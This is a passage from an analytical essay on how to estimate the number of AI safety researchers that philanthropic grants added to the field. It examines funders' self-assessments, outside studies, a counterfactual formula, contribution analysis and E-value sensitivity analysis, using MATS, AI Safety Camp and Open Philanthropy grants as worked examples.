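It's also unclear how her ratio translates into researchers per dollar. She was deciding where to spend her working time, so she may have been comparing what one grantmaker could achieve on each team. Suppose a technical grantmaker gives away $10 million a year and adds 10 researchers, while a capacity-building grantmaker gives away $5 million and adds 50. Capacity-building is then five times as effective per grantmaker and ten times as effective per dollar. If the capacity-building grantmaker gave away $20 million to add the same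 50, capacity-building would still be five times as effective per grantmaker but only 2.5 times as effective per dollar. "Impact" also covers the value of the research, so a technical grant that brought in many people could still do badly by her standard if they produced little.

Even a rough ratio matters a lot for estimating the donors' total effect. Suppose donors spent $80 million on technical research, which added one researcher per million dollars, and $20 million on capacity-building, which added five per million. The grants together added 80 + 100 = 180 researchers. An analyst who applied the capacity-building rate to the whole $100 million would estimate 500.

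Bergal wrote the post to persuade more people to do capacity-building, and it advertises jobs at organisations her team funds. She invited comments from people outside capacity-building, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving also funds. He thought capacity-building had gone well, but found it "very unclear" whether MATS's approach or Redwood's had done more for technical safety research.

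Bergal accepts that some programmes may do harm, for example by misrepresenting the subject or putting off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic. If a programme brings in 30 researchers and discourages 10 who would have joined the field anyway, it adds only 20.

### Missing assessments of university grants

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other donors, Coefficient Giving lists successes from ten years of grantmaking. One is a grant to Percy Liang at Stanford for Cybench, a test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Cybench is now a standard part of pre-release checks on leading models, which is good evidence that the grant paid for useful work. But Liang was already an established AI researcher, and Coefficient Giving doesn't say in the appeal whether he or his students would otherwise have worked on something else.

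The appeal also mentions scholarships for doctoral students and money for people changing careers. Some recipients went on to do "foundational work" or start organisations. The appeal doesn't give the number of recipients, so a reader can't work out how many did neither, let alone how many would have done the same work without the money.

In its appeal to new donors, the largest funder concedes that progress in AI has "significantly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety". This concession helps the appeal, because more researchers mean more projects for new donors to support. It is still useful to an analyst, because the funder is acknowledging a major cause of growth other than its own grants.

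No fuller public retrospective on the university grants seems to be available, so the $1.2 million contribution to the competition is much better documented than the roughly $17.5 million for the Berkeley centre or the $8.7 million for doctoral fellows.

A member of Open Philanthropy's technical AI staff wrote in an online discussion that most of the fellowship's recipients were not early-career AI safety researchers. Another participant replied that the case for funding them must then be quite different. If the fellows were strong machine learning students from outside the field, fewer of them would end up in it, but the fellowship also had more opportunity to change what they worked on. For example, if 18 of 40 fellows went into safety and only 4 would have done so without the award, the fellowship would have added 14 researchers. If 36 went into safety but 24 would have done so anyway,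 it would have added only 12. The remark is a reason to doubt that all 40 belong in *N*, but it doesn't show that the fellowship had little effect.

### What funders know and why they publish

A funder's account is often the only source for the facts that matter most. No outsider could have learned from the list of winners that eight projects were below the bar, or that Amodei had rescued four. Funders also see budgets, rejected proposals and the other offers that applicants mention. But they usually publish for a purpose, and that purpose affects which of these facts they include.

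One purpose of these assessments is to raise money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began working with other donors in earnest in 2024, and says they provided more than $200 million of its giving in 2025. It tells new donors that it can typically recommend AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures would fund. An organisation making that case has little reason to dwell on past grants that changed nothing. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was not yet seeking outside money on this scale, which may be one reason it wrote more freely about a grant's small effect.

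Funders also need staff. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes Coefficient Giving as "an excellent place to do this work" and says the organization had to close a call for proposals because it lacked the staff to run it alongside other work. Both statements may be accurate, but they encourage the reader to think that each additional grantmaker, and each grant they make, has a large effect.

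Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects in 2017 so that its rough impressions would not damage anyone's reputation. That was considerate and probably made the assessment franker, but outsiders therefore cannot look up the eight projects, ask the researchers what they would have done otherwise, or check whether they still work on safety. Staff at the Future of Life Institute reviewed the page before publication, which can correct mistakes but may also soften criticism.

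Assessors may also have personal ties to what they assess. Dewey had helped run the competition. The assessment praises Jacob Steinhardt's 2016 workshop, and Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Berger discloses in his 2026 letter that his wife works at MATS. Readers can use such disclosures to see where to be careful, but not to work out how much to adjust the claims.

These pressures can also give a funder reason to understate its influence. Open Philanthropy had such a reason after critics suggested that it had too much influence over AI policy, and in its review of 2023 it stressed how much its grantees disagree with one another. Admissions that reflect badly on a funder, such as the small effect Open Philanthropy reported in 2017 or its disappointment with technical grants, are more persuasive than its lists of successes. But without numbers, an analyst can't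 use them to estimate *N*₀.

### Outside accounts

People outside the funders have less reason to praise the grants, but most have studied a different question. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues' *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) examines how a community forms and sustains itself around shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It covers online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, meaning that the researchers observed the community's practices, and highlights its findings about close-knit networks and reliance on trust and reputation.

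Ahmed and colleagues make a strong case that money and ideas spread together. They argue that the FTX Future Fund helped bring the community's ideas into the mainstream in 2022, and they note that the community was still thriving after the fund was gone. That could mean the fund's money had already had its effect, that other donors replaced it, or that the community never depended on it. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because it covers one community, has no comparison group, and does not estimate how many researchers the money brought in.

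*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also finds influence on ideas. It says that effective altruism heavily influences the direction of AI safety, and it connects several standard research problems to earlier writing about existential risk, such as preventing harmful side effects to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips regardless of the harm it causes. The paper's network analysis measures co-authorship across more than 6,000 safety and ethics papers but doesn't measure funding. Researchers can publish together without a grant, and a resemblance between two ideas doesn't establish that one led anyone to work on the other.

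Campos and Schiff come closer to a causal history in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They argue that close ties to major donors help explain the movement's rise within leading companies during the 2010s, and that it went from niche to mainstream in the 2020s after generative AI became popular. That sequence is plausible, but they do not estimate how much of the growth in researchers came from donors and how much from the popularity of generative AI.

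One episode they recount shows that donors can influence the field in ways a list of grants would miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the institute's lead donor, who then became DeepMind's first investor. DeepMind makes up more than half of McAleese's technical headcount for 2015, so the introduction may have affected the size of the early field. But DeepMind might have found another investor, and Thiel invested before 2015, so the episode affects the starting headcount more than the growth since then.

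Journalists have reported more directly on why researchers took up the subject. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" that easily attracts students. The article links the change to the idea of transformative AI becoming mainstream, which suggests organic growth in universities. It also says that non-profits rely on donors because American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. Both observations rest on a few interviews, and Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it is only partly independent.

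In the same article, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what individual parts of a neural network do) to Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". If he is right, donors changed what safety researchers study. But researchers who switched from another safety topic don't change *N*, and Hendrycks doesn't say how many came from outside safety.

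The outside accounts therefore provide fairly good evidence that donors influenced the field's ideas. They add little evidence about donors' effect on the number of researchers, although ideas can also bring researchers into the field.

### What a checkable assessment would publish

The 2017 assessment is a good place to start, because it already contains part of what an outsider would need.

| What to publish | What the 2017 assessment gives |
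|---|---|
| A ranking of all applicants, with the cutoff and the sums they asked for | About eight winners were below the bar |
| The projects that would win with and without the donor's share, listed before the decision | An estimate made two years later |
| Each applicant's other offers, and the probability of doing the work anyway | Phrases such as "somewhat likely", for some groups of projects |
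| Where successful and unsuccessful applicants work at fixed dates | Nothing |
| Whether the students whom the grants paid for stayed in the field | Nothing |
| Each grantee's papers before, during and after the grant | A total of 43 papers |
| Results for every grant, including failures | Brief descriptions of about 29 projects, and progress reports on eight |
| The assessors' ties to grantees, and who saw the draft | Most of this |

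Before Open Philanthropy decided, the institute could easily have listed the projects it would fund without the donor's share ($6 million) and with it ($7.2 million), along with the size of each grant. Readers would then know whether the extra money paid for eight projects, three projects and some larger budgets, or only larger budgets.

Numerical probabilities would also be much better than phrases. "Somewhat likely" could mean a 55% chance or an 80% chance. For the eight grants to the effective altruism community, the first would imply 3.6 added projects and the second 1.6. The donor could test its probabilities against what happened to rejected proposals of similar quality, just as a survey can test applicants' own predictions.

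The results should be separate for each type of grant and cover every grant of that type in a given year. A reader could then see MATS alongside whatever else the organisation funded in 2019.

An outside analyst could assess the grants while still protecting grantees. The analyst could get the names in confidence, contact both successful and unsuccessful applicants, and publish only totals. In a small competition, totals might still identify somebody, so the analyst could combine several years of results or wait until the careers of those involved no longer depend on them. The analyst should also be free to publish without the funder's approval.

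Some of the information has to be recorded before the award, and the current pace of grantmaking makes that harder. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. The institute is meant to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Before each mathematician accepts a place, the institute could ask how likely they would be to work on safety without it. This would take ten minutes per person, and nobody could reliably reconstruct the answers in 2030.

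## Combining the evidence into a range

Few donors recorded such answers for the grants they have already made, so an analyst has to build an estimate from partial evidence. A formula helps to separate what somebody has measured from what is still a guess:

researchers added = Δ*N* × *r* × *q* + *S* − *D*.

| Term | Meaning | Evidence that informs it |
|---|---|---|
| Δ*N* | Net entrants: people who joined the field minus people who left | Headcounts that use the same list and rules at both dates |
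| *r* | Share of entrants whom a grant reached | Grant records, alumni lists, a random sample of researchers |
| *q* | Chance that a person reached would not otherwise have entered | Near-miss applicants, plans recorded before the award, career histories |
| *S* | Spillovers: people who entered because of a grant that did not reach them | Comparisons between departments, interviews with colleagues |
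| *D* | People displaced: those who stayed out because someone a grant brought in took their place | Employers' accounts of who else they would have hired |

A grant reaches someone if it pays them, trains them or pays for the job they take. If a funded student persuades an office mate to join the field, the office mate belongs in *S*, and including him in *r* as well would count him twice.

Economists reason similarly about public spending. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide*, which the British government has since withdrawn, explains how to assess the additional impact of housing and local growth projects. For example, a new business park adds little to a town if its tenants moved from the town's old one.

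### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that the technical field gained 300 full-time equivalents between 2022 and 2025, the difference between McAleese's rounded totals. Suppose also that grants reached 60% of them, or 180 people, and that each of those people had a 50% to 90% chance of entering anyway. Then *q* lies between 0.5 and 0.1, and the grants added between

300 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 18 and 300 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 90 researchers.

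That is 6% to 30% of the growth, before spillovers and displacement. Only the 300 comes from a count. The other inputs are assumptions.

The range for *q* has some support from AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams with a mentor for a few weeks. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, covers 101 people from three of its camps. Of these, 48 had published something on AI or AI safety, and 21 had done so only after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Holton and Yagudin then excluded anyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people who had plausibly changed course.

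Eight is 17% of the 48 authors and 38% of the 21 new ones, and both percentages fall inside the assumed range. The assessment's headline figure is that 5–10% of participants became researchers who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. This figure should not be used as *q* in the formula, because it is a share of everyone who attended, whereas *q* is a share of only those who took up safety research.

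The count of eight is a judgement rather than a measurement, because a newcomer without research experience may have been heading into the field anyway. Of 24 survey respondents, four called the camp pivotal, and eight others said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and the directors of the firm that carried it out had attended the camp. But Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed, and was surprised to find several.

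The evidence so far concerns the loss of a single programme. Someone rejected by one camp can apply to another, which donors may also fund. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done without the programme, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment. The independent researchers would still have needed an income. Holton and Yagudin estimate that the Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, pays about $80,000 a year to support one researcher. If there were no donors at all, some people who would have stayed in the field without MATS might therefore have left it, so *q* is higher for philanthropy as a whole than for any single programme.

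### Where the 60% comes from

The 60% in the example matches a figure from the funder's 2023 survey, but the survey can't supply *r* because the funder found some of the respondents through organisations it supported. *r* also has to cover everyone who entered technical safety research between 2022 and 2025, and many of them arrived after the survey.

The survey figure could also be too low. It covers grantees of one team at one funder, so it omits people whom other donors reached. It also omits anyone who took a funded course but didn't rank it among their four main influences.

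*q* has to refer to the same people as *r*, however the analyst defines reach. Suppose that 180 of the 300 entrants name a funded programme as a major influence and that 30% of them needed it, which gives 54 additional researchers. Another 90 only went to a funded talk, and 5% of those needed it, which adds four or five more. In total, the grants reached 270 people and added about 58 researchers. An analyst who raises *r* to 90% to include the talks, but keeps *q* at the first group's 30%, will get 81.

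### Which input matters most

In a middle case, *r* is 60% and *q* is 30%, so the grants added 54 people, or 18% of the growth. The table changes one input at a time from this case. The range for net entrants reflects the dispute over whom McAleese's 2022 count left out, and the other ranges are for illustration.

| Input | Values tried | Researchers added | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net entrants | 200 to 400 | 36 to 72 | 18% |
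| Share reached by grants | 40% to 80% | 36 to 72 | 12% to 24% |
| Chance of not entering otherwise | 10% to 50% | 18 to 90 | 6% to 30% |
| Spillovers | 0 to 20 people | 54 to 74 | 18% to 25% |
| Displacement | 20 to 0 people | 34 to 54 | 11% to 18% |

The estimate depends most on *q*, the chance that a researcher would not have entered the field otherwise. If every value in the first three ranges is equally likely and the inputs vary independently, *q* accounts for about 63% of the variance in the number of researchers added, and the other two inputs account for about 16% each. An error of a given size in *q* also changes the estimate by a larger proportion when *q* is low. For example, lowering *q* from 10% to 5% halves the estimate.

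A good study of rejected applicants would therefore narrow the range much more than a better headcount would. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) audits 17 programmes and finds that none had a comparison group or followed up on the people it rejected. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims. The audit recommends pooling application scores from several programmes, since most cohorts are too small to study alone. It then recommends looking up who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, information that is mostly available on LinkedIn.

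In the comments, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, objects to choosing fellows by lottery because he thinks little time remains before AI reaches human level and a weaker cohort would be a serious loss. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, which would not change who gets in. Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times and never published the results, so better evidence on *q* may already exist.

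### Jobs that someone else would have filled

Even a perfect estimate of *q* would not account for displacement. According to the audit, a placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have entered it otherwise and no one equally good would have taken the job. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on the second condition. The audit's closest example is from 80,000 Hours, which reports 15 placements where the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

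The expected displacement depends on what is limiting the field's growth. Suppose safety organisations have 10 junior vacancies and 15 suitable applicants. A grant that trains another 10 people leaves the number of hires at 10, while a grant that pays for five more posts raises it to 15. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026. If junior posts grow more slowly than that, many of the fellows will be competing with one another for jobs.

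80,000 Hours says that some organisations struggle to fill senior posts at all, because few of the hundreds of applicants have the skills and those few get several offers. A grant that prepares someone for a senior post is therefore much more likely to add a person to the field than one that prepares someone for a less senior post.

### The years before 2022

The same formula probably attributes a larger share of the earlier growth to donors, because people had fewer other ways to enter the field. AI Safety Camp, the oldest programme in the audit, started only in 2018. Britain had no AI Security Institute yet, and a student rejected by one group might have found no other group to try.

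McAleese's list adds 208 technical full-time equivalents between 2015 and 2021. If, for illustration, *r* stays at 60% and *q* ranges from 30% to 70%, the grants added 37 to 87 people, or 18% to 42% of the growth. The range for the later period is 6% to 30%, but the whole difference comes from the assumption about *q*.

One argument for a lower *q* in those years is that people entering the field might have been determined enough to find a way in without help. A commenter on Holton and Yagudin's assessment recalls that the 2018 camp accepted about 80% of its applicants, because nearly all of them were already serious about the subject. But they would still have needed a salary, and in 2018 very few employers outside philanthropy would have paid one for this work.

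### Adding people and bringing them in sooner

If grants bring 90 people into the field two years earlier than they would have come otherwise, the eventual headcount is unchanged, but the field gains 90 × 2 = 180 person-years of work.

So *q* depends on the date. Without the grants, 90 of the 180 people they reached in the main example might have been outside the field in 2025, but only 18 in 2030. In that case, *q* is 50% in 2025 and 10% in 2030, and the two ends of the range describe the same people at different times. Analysts who disagree about whether donors caused 6% or 30% of the growth should first check that they mean the same year.

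Kidd says MATS exists mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants, who are presumably the most likely to succeed without it. In MATS's survey of its early alumni, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These figures measure time saved on a single piece of work, not how much sooner anyone started a career.

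The figure of 180 person-years also depends on when people leave. If everyone stops work at a fixed date, perhaps because they expect AI systems to take over the research by then, arriving early adds two years of work per person. If everyone leaves after ten years, arriving early only means that the same ten years of work happen sooner.

Starting research careers earlier may still be valuable. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates the research that participants would do with and without each programme, and treats a year of research as 20% less valuable for every year it is delayed. At that rate, the first two years of a ten-year career account for 40% of its value. The Center also mentions the opposite view, that the most useful work will need more advanced models than exist now, which would make an early start less valuable.

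The Center for AI Safety's reason for the 20% also blurs the distinction between speeding up the field's growth and adding researchers to it. The Center reasons that new research topics often grow exponentially at first, so interpretability might have 20% more researchers today if it had started a year earlier. On that logic, 90 people who arrive two years early would bring in others, and the field would end up with about 40 more people than it would have had (90 × 1.2² − 90). This holds only if growth depends on how many researchers are already there to teach and hire. If growth depends instead on ChatGPT and company budgets, the early arrivals have no lasting effect on the number of researchers.

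The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that most of its inputs came from "a short moment of thought" followed by adjustments. It also compares the student programmes with a hypothetical grant that moves a scientist from research with almost no relevance to safety onto a highly relevant topic. That assumes *q* is 100%, and if *q* were 30%, the grant would achieve less than a third as much.

### Contribution analysis

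Some of the donors' influence will never have a comparison group. For example, nobody can observe how 2015 would have gone without the Future of Life Institute's open letter of that January. Evaluators of aid programmes often have the same problem, and John Mayne, who had worked in Canada's audit office, devised *contribution analysis* to address it.

*Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 brief that Mayne wrote for ILAC, sets out the method. The evaluator writes down each step by which the programme is supposed to produce its result, with the assumptions and risks at each step, then gathers the existing evidence on every step and on other causes. The evaluator assembles this into an account, collects more evidence where the account is weakest, and revises it. Mayne accepts that a programme contributed if the reasoning behind it is plausible, the activities took place, the expected steps followed,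 and the evaluator has either ruled out other causes or recognised their contribution.

His example is a project that trained agricultural research organisations to plan and evaluate their work. The workshops were meant to improve planning. Better planning would then become routine, which would improve management and benefit farming programmes. One risk he lists is that an organisation will adopt the new methods only partly, to show donors it is interested. Professors who relabel their work to get a safety grant do much the same thing.

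For MATS, the steps might be that a grant pays for mentors, participants become better researchers, safety organisations hire them, and the field grows. Records can confirm the first step, and alumni surveys give some support to the second and third. No public evidence supports the last step, and ChatGPT and company hiring could also explain the field's growth. Mayne allows a lighter version of the method that checks only whether the programme delivered its services. This version suits vaccination because earlier research has established that the vaccine works, but no earlier research has established how many researchers a field gains for every hundred trained.

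*Contribution Analysis Applied* tries contribution analysis on two evaluations. It concludes that the method has much to offer but needs further development, and notes that few studies had used it despite the attention it had received. *Knowledge Exchange Funding Novel Evaluation Methods* picks contribution analysis as one of the two most suitable ways to evaluate HEIF, a British fund that helps universities share their knowledge with business and the public.

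Contribution analysis can't establish how much growth donors caused, although Ton (2024), in *CDI@10*, proposes that it should replace impact evaluation. Ton credits Mayne with opening up evaluation to other methods where statistical estimates of net effects were inappropriate. Mayne warns that "to what extent" may have no meaningful answer when many causes are at work, and recommends judging whether a programme made a difference at all. A good contribution analysis could persuade a sceptic that *q* is above zero for MATS, but could not show whether it is 10% or 50%.

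### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

If there is a comparison group, the analyst can't adjust for an unrecorded difference between the groups, but can calculate how large it would have to be to explain the whole result.

VanderWeele and Ding, in *Sensitivity analysis in observational research*, introduce a measure of this called the *E-value*. Let *RR* be the share of funded people who enter the field divided by the share of unfunded people who do. For *RR* above 1,

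E-value = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1)).

The E-value is the strength of hidden differences between funded and unfunded people that could explain away the whole result. A hidden trait could do so if it were that many times as common among funded people and also multiplied the chance of entering the field by the same number, but not if its links to both funding and entry were weaker.

VanderWeele and Ding illustrate the measure with a study in which babies fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed babies, which gives an E-value of about 7.3. The study had not measured smoking, so a critic might suspect that mothers who smoked were less likely to breastfeed and more likely to have babies with weak lungs. But to explain the entire result, smoking would need a risk ratio of about seven for each of those associations, which is probably far higher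 than the true values.

The estimated effect of safety fellowships is harder to defend. In an earlier invented example, 50% of fellows and 26% of matched students went into safety, a ratio of 1.9 and an E-value of about 3.3. A strong earlier interest in AI risk was five times as common among the fellows and made a student four times as likely to go into safety. Both numbers exceed 3.3, so interest alone could produce the gap. With such a strong trait, only a very large difference between fellows and other students would be convincing.

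Suppose the shares were 75% and 15% instead, a ratio of 5. The most that a trait with links of 5 and 4 can contribute is a factor of

(5 × 4) / (5 + 4 − 1) = 2.5,

so the fellowship itself must have at least doubled the chance of entering (5 ÷ 2.5 = 2). At least half of the fellows in the field would then be outside it without the award, which puts *q* at 50% or more. In this way, an analyst can turn an imperfect comparison into a lower limit for the formula.

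*A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* shows that such limits are not always sharp. For some values, no real trait could bias the estimate as much as the calculation allows, so the true effect may be larger than the limit suggests. The calculation also accounts only for hidden differences between people, not for relabelled papers or alumni who never answered the survey.

### A ladder of claims

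Statements about what donors achieved range from the easily checked to the very demanding. The table puts the easiest first.

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Funded people work in the field | Where every grantee works, including those who ignored the survey |
| Grants reached a given share of entrants | A random sample of entrants, checked against the records of all the main donors |
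| Grants helped some people to enter | Dated career histories, or a contribution analysis that takes other causes seriously |
| A programme raised its participants' chance of entering | A lottery or near-miss applicants, with a test for hidden differences |
| The programme added people rather than bringing them in sooner | The same comparison, repeated for several years |
| The programme made the field larger | Employers' accounts of who else they would have hired, and evidence of spillovers |
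| Philanthropic funding caused a given share of the field's growth | Estimates of *r*, *q*, *S* and *D* for every main type of grant, a consistent headcount, and a counterfactual with no grants from any donor |

The audit quotes two programmes that make the first claim. LASR Labs, which trains safety researchers, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gives a figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. Talos's figure is better evidence because it shows how many people it covers, but neither programme can support the fourth claim without knowing what happened to the applicants it rejected.

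Even a lottery at MATS would establish *q* only for MATS fellows. The last claim would still need a separate estimate for professors with research grants.

Anyone who makes the last claim should state it as a range with its assumptions, for example "6% to 30% of technical growth from 2022 to 2025, if grants reached 60% of entrants and 50% to 90% of those entrants would have joined the field by 2025 anyway". A reader who thinks grants reached only 40% of entrants can then recalculate the range as 4% to 20%.
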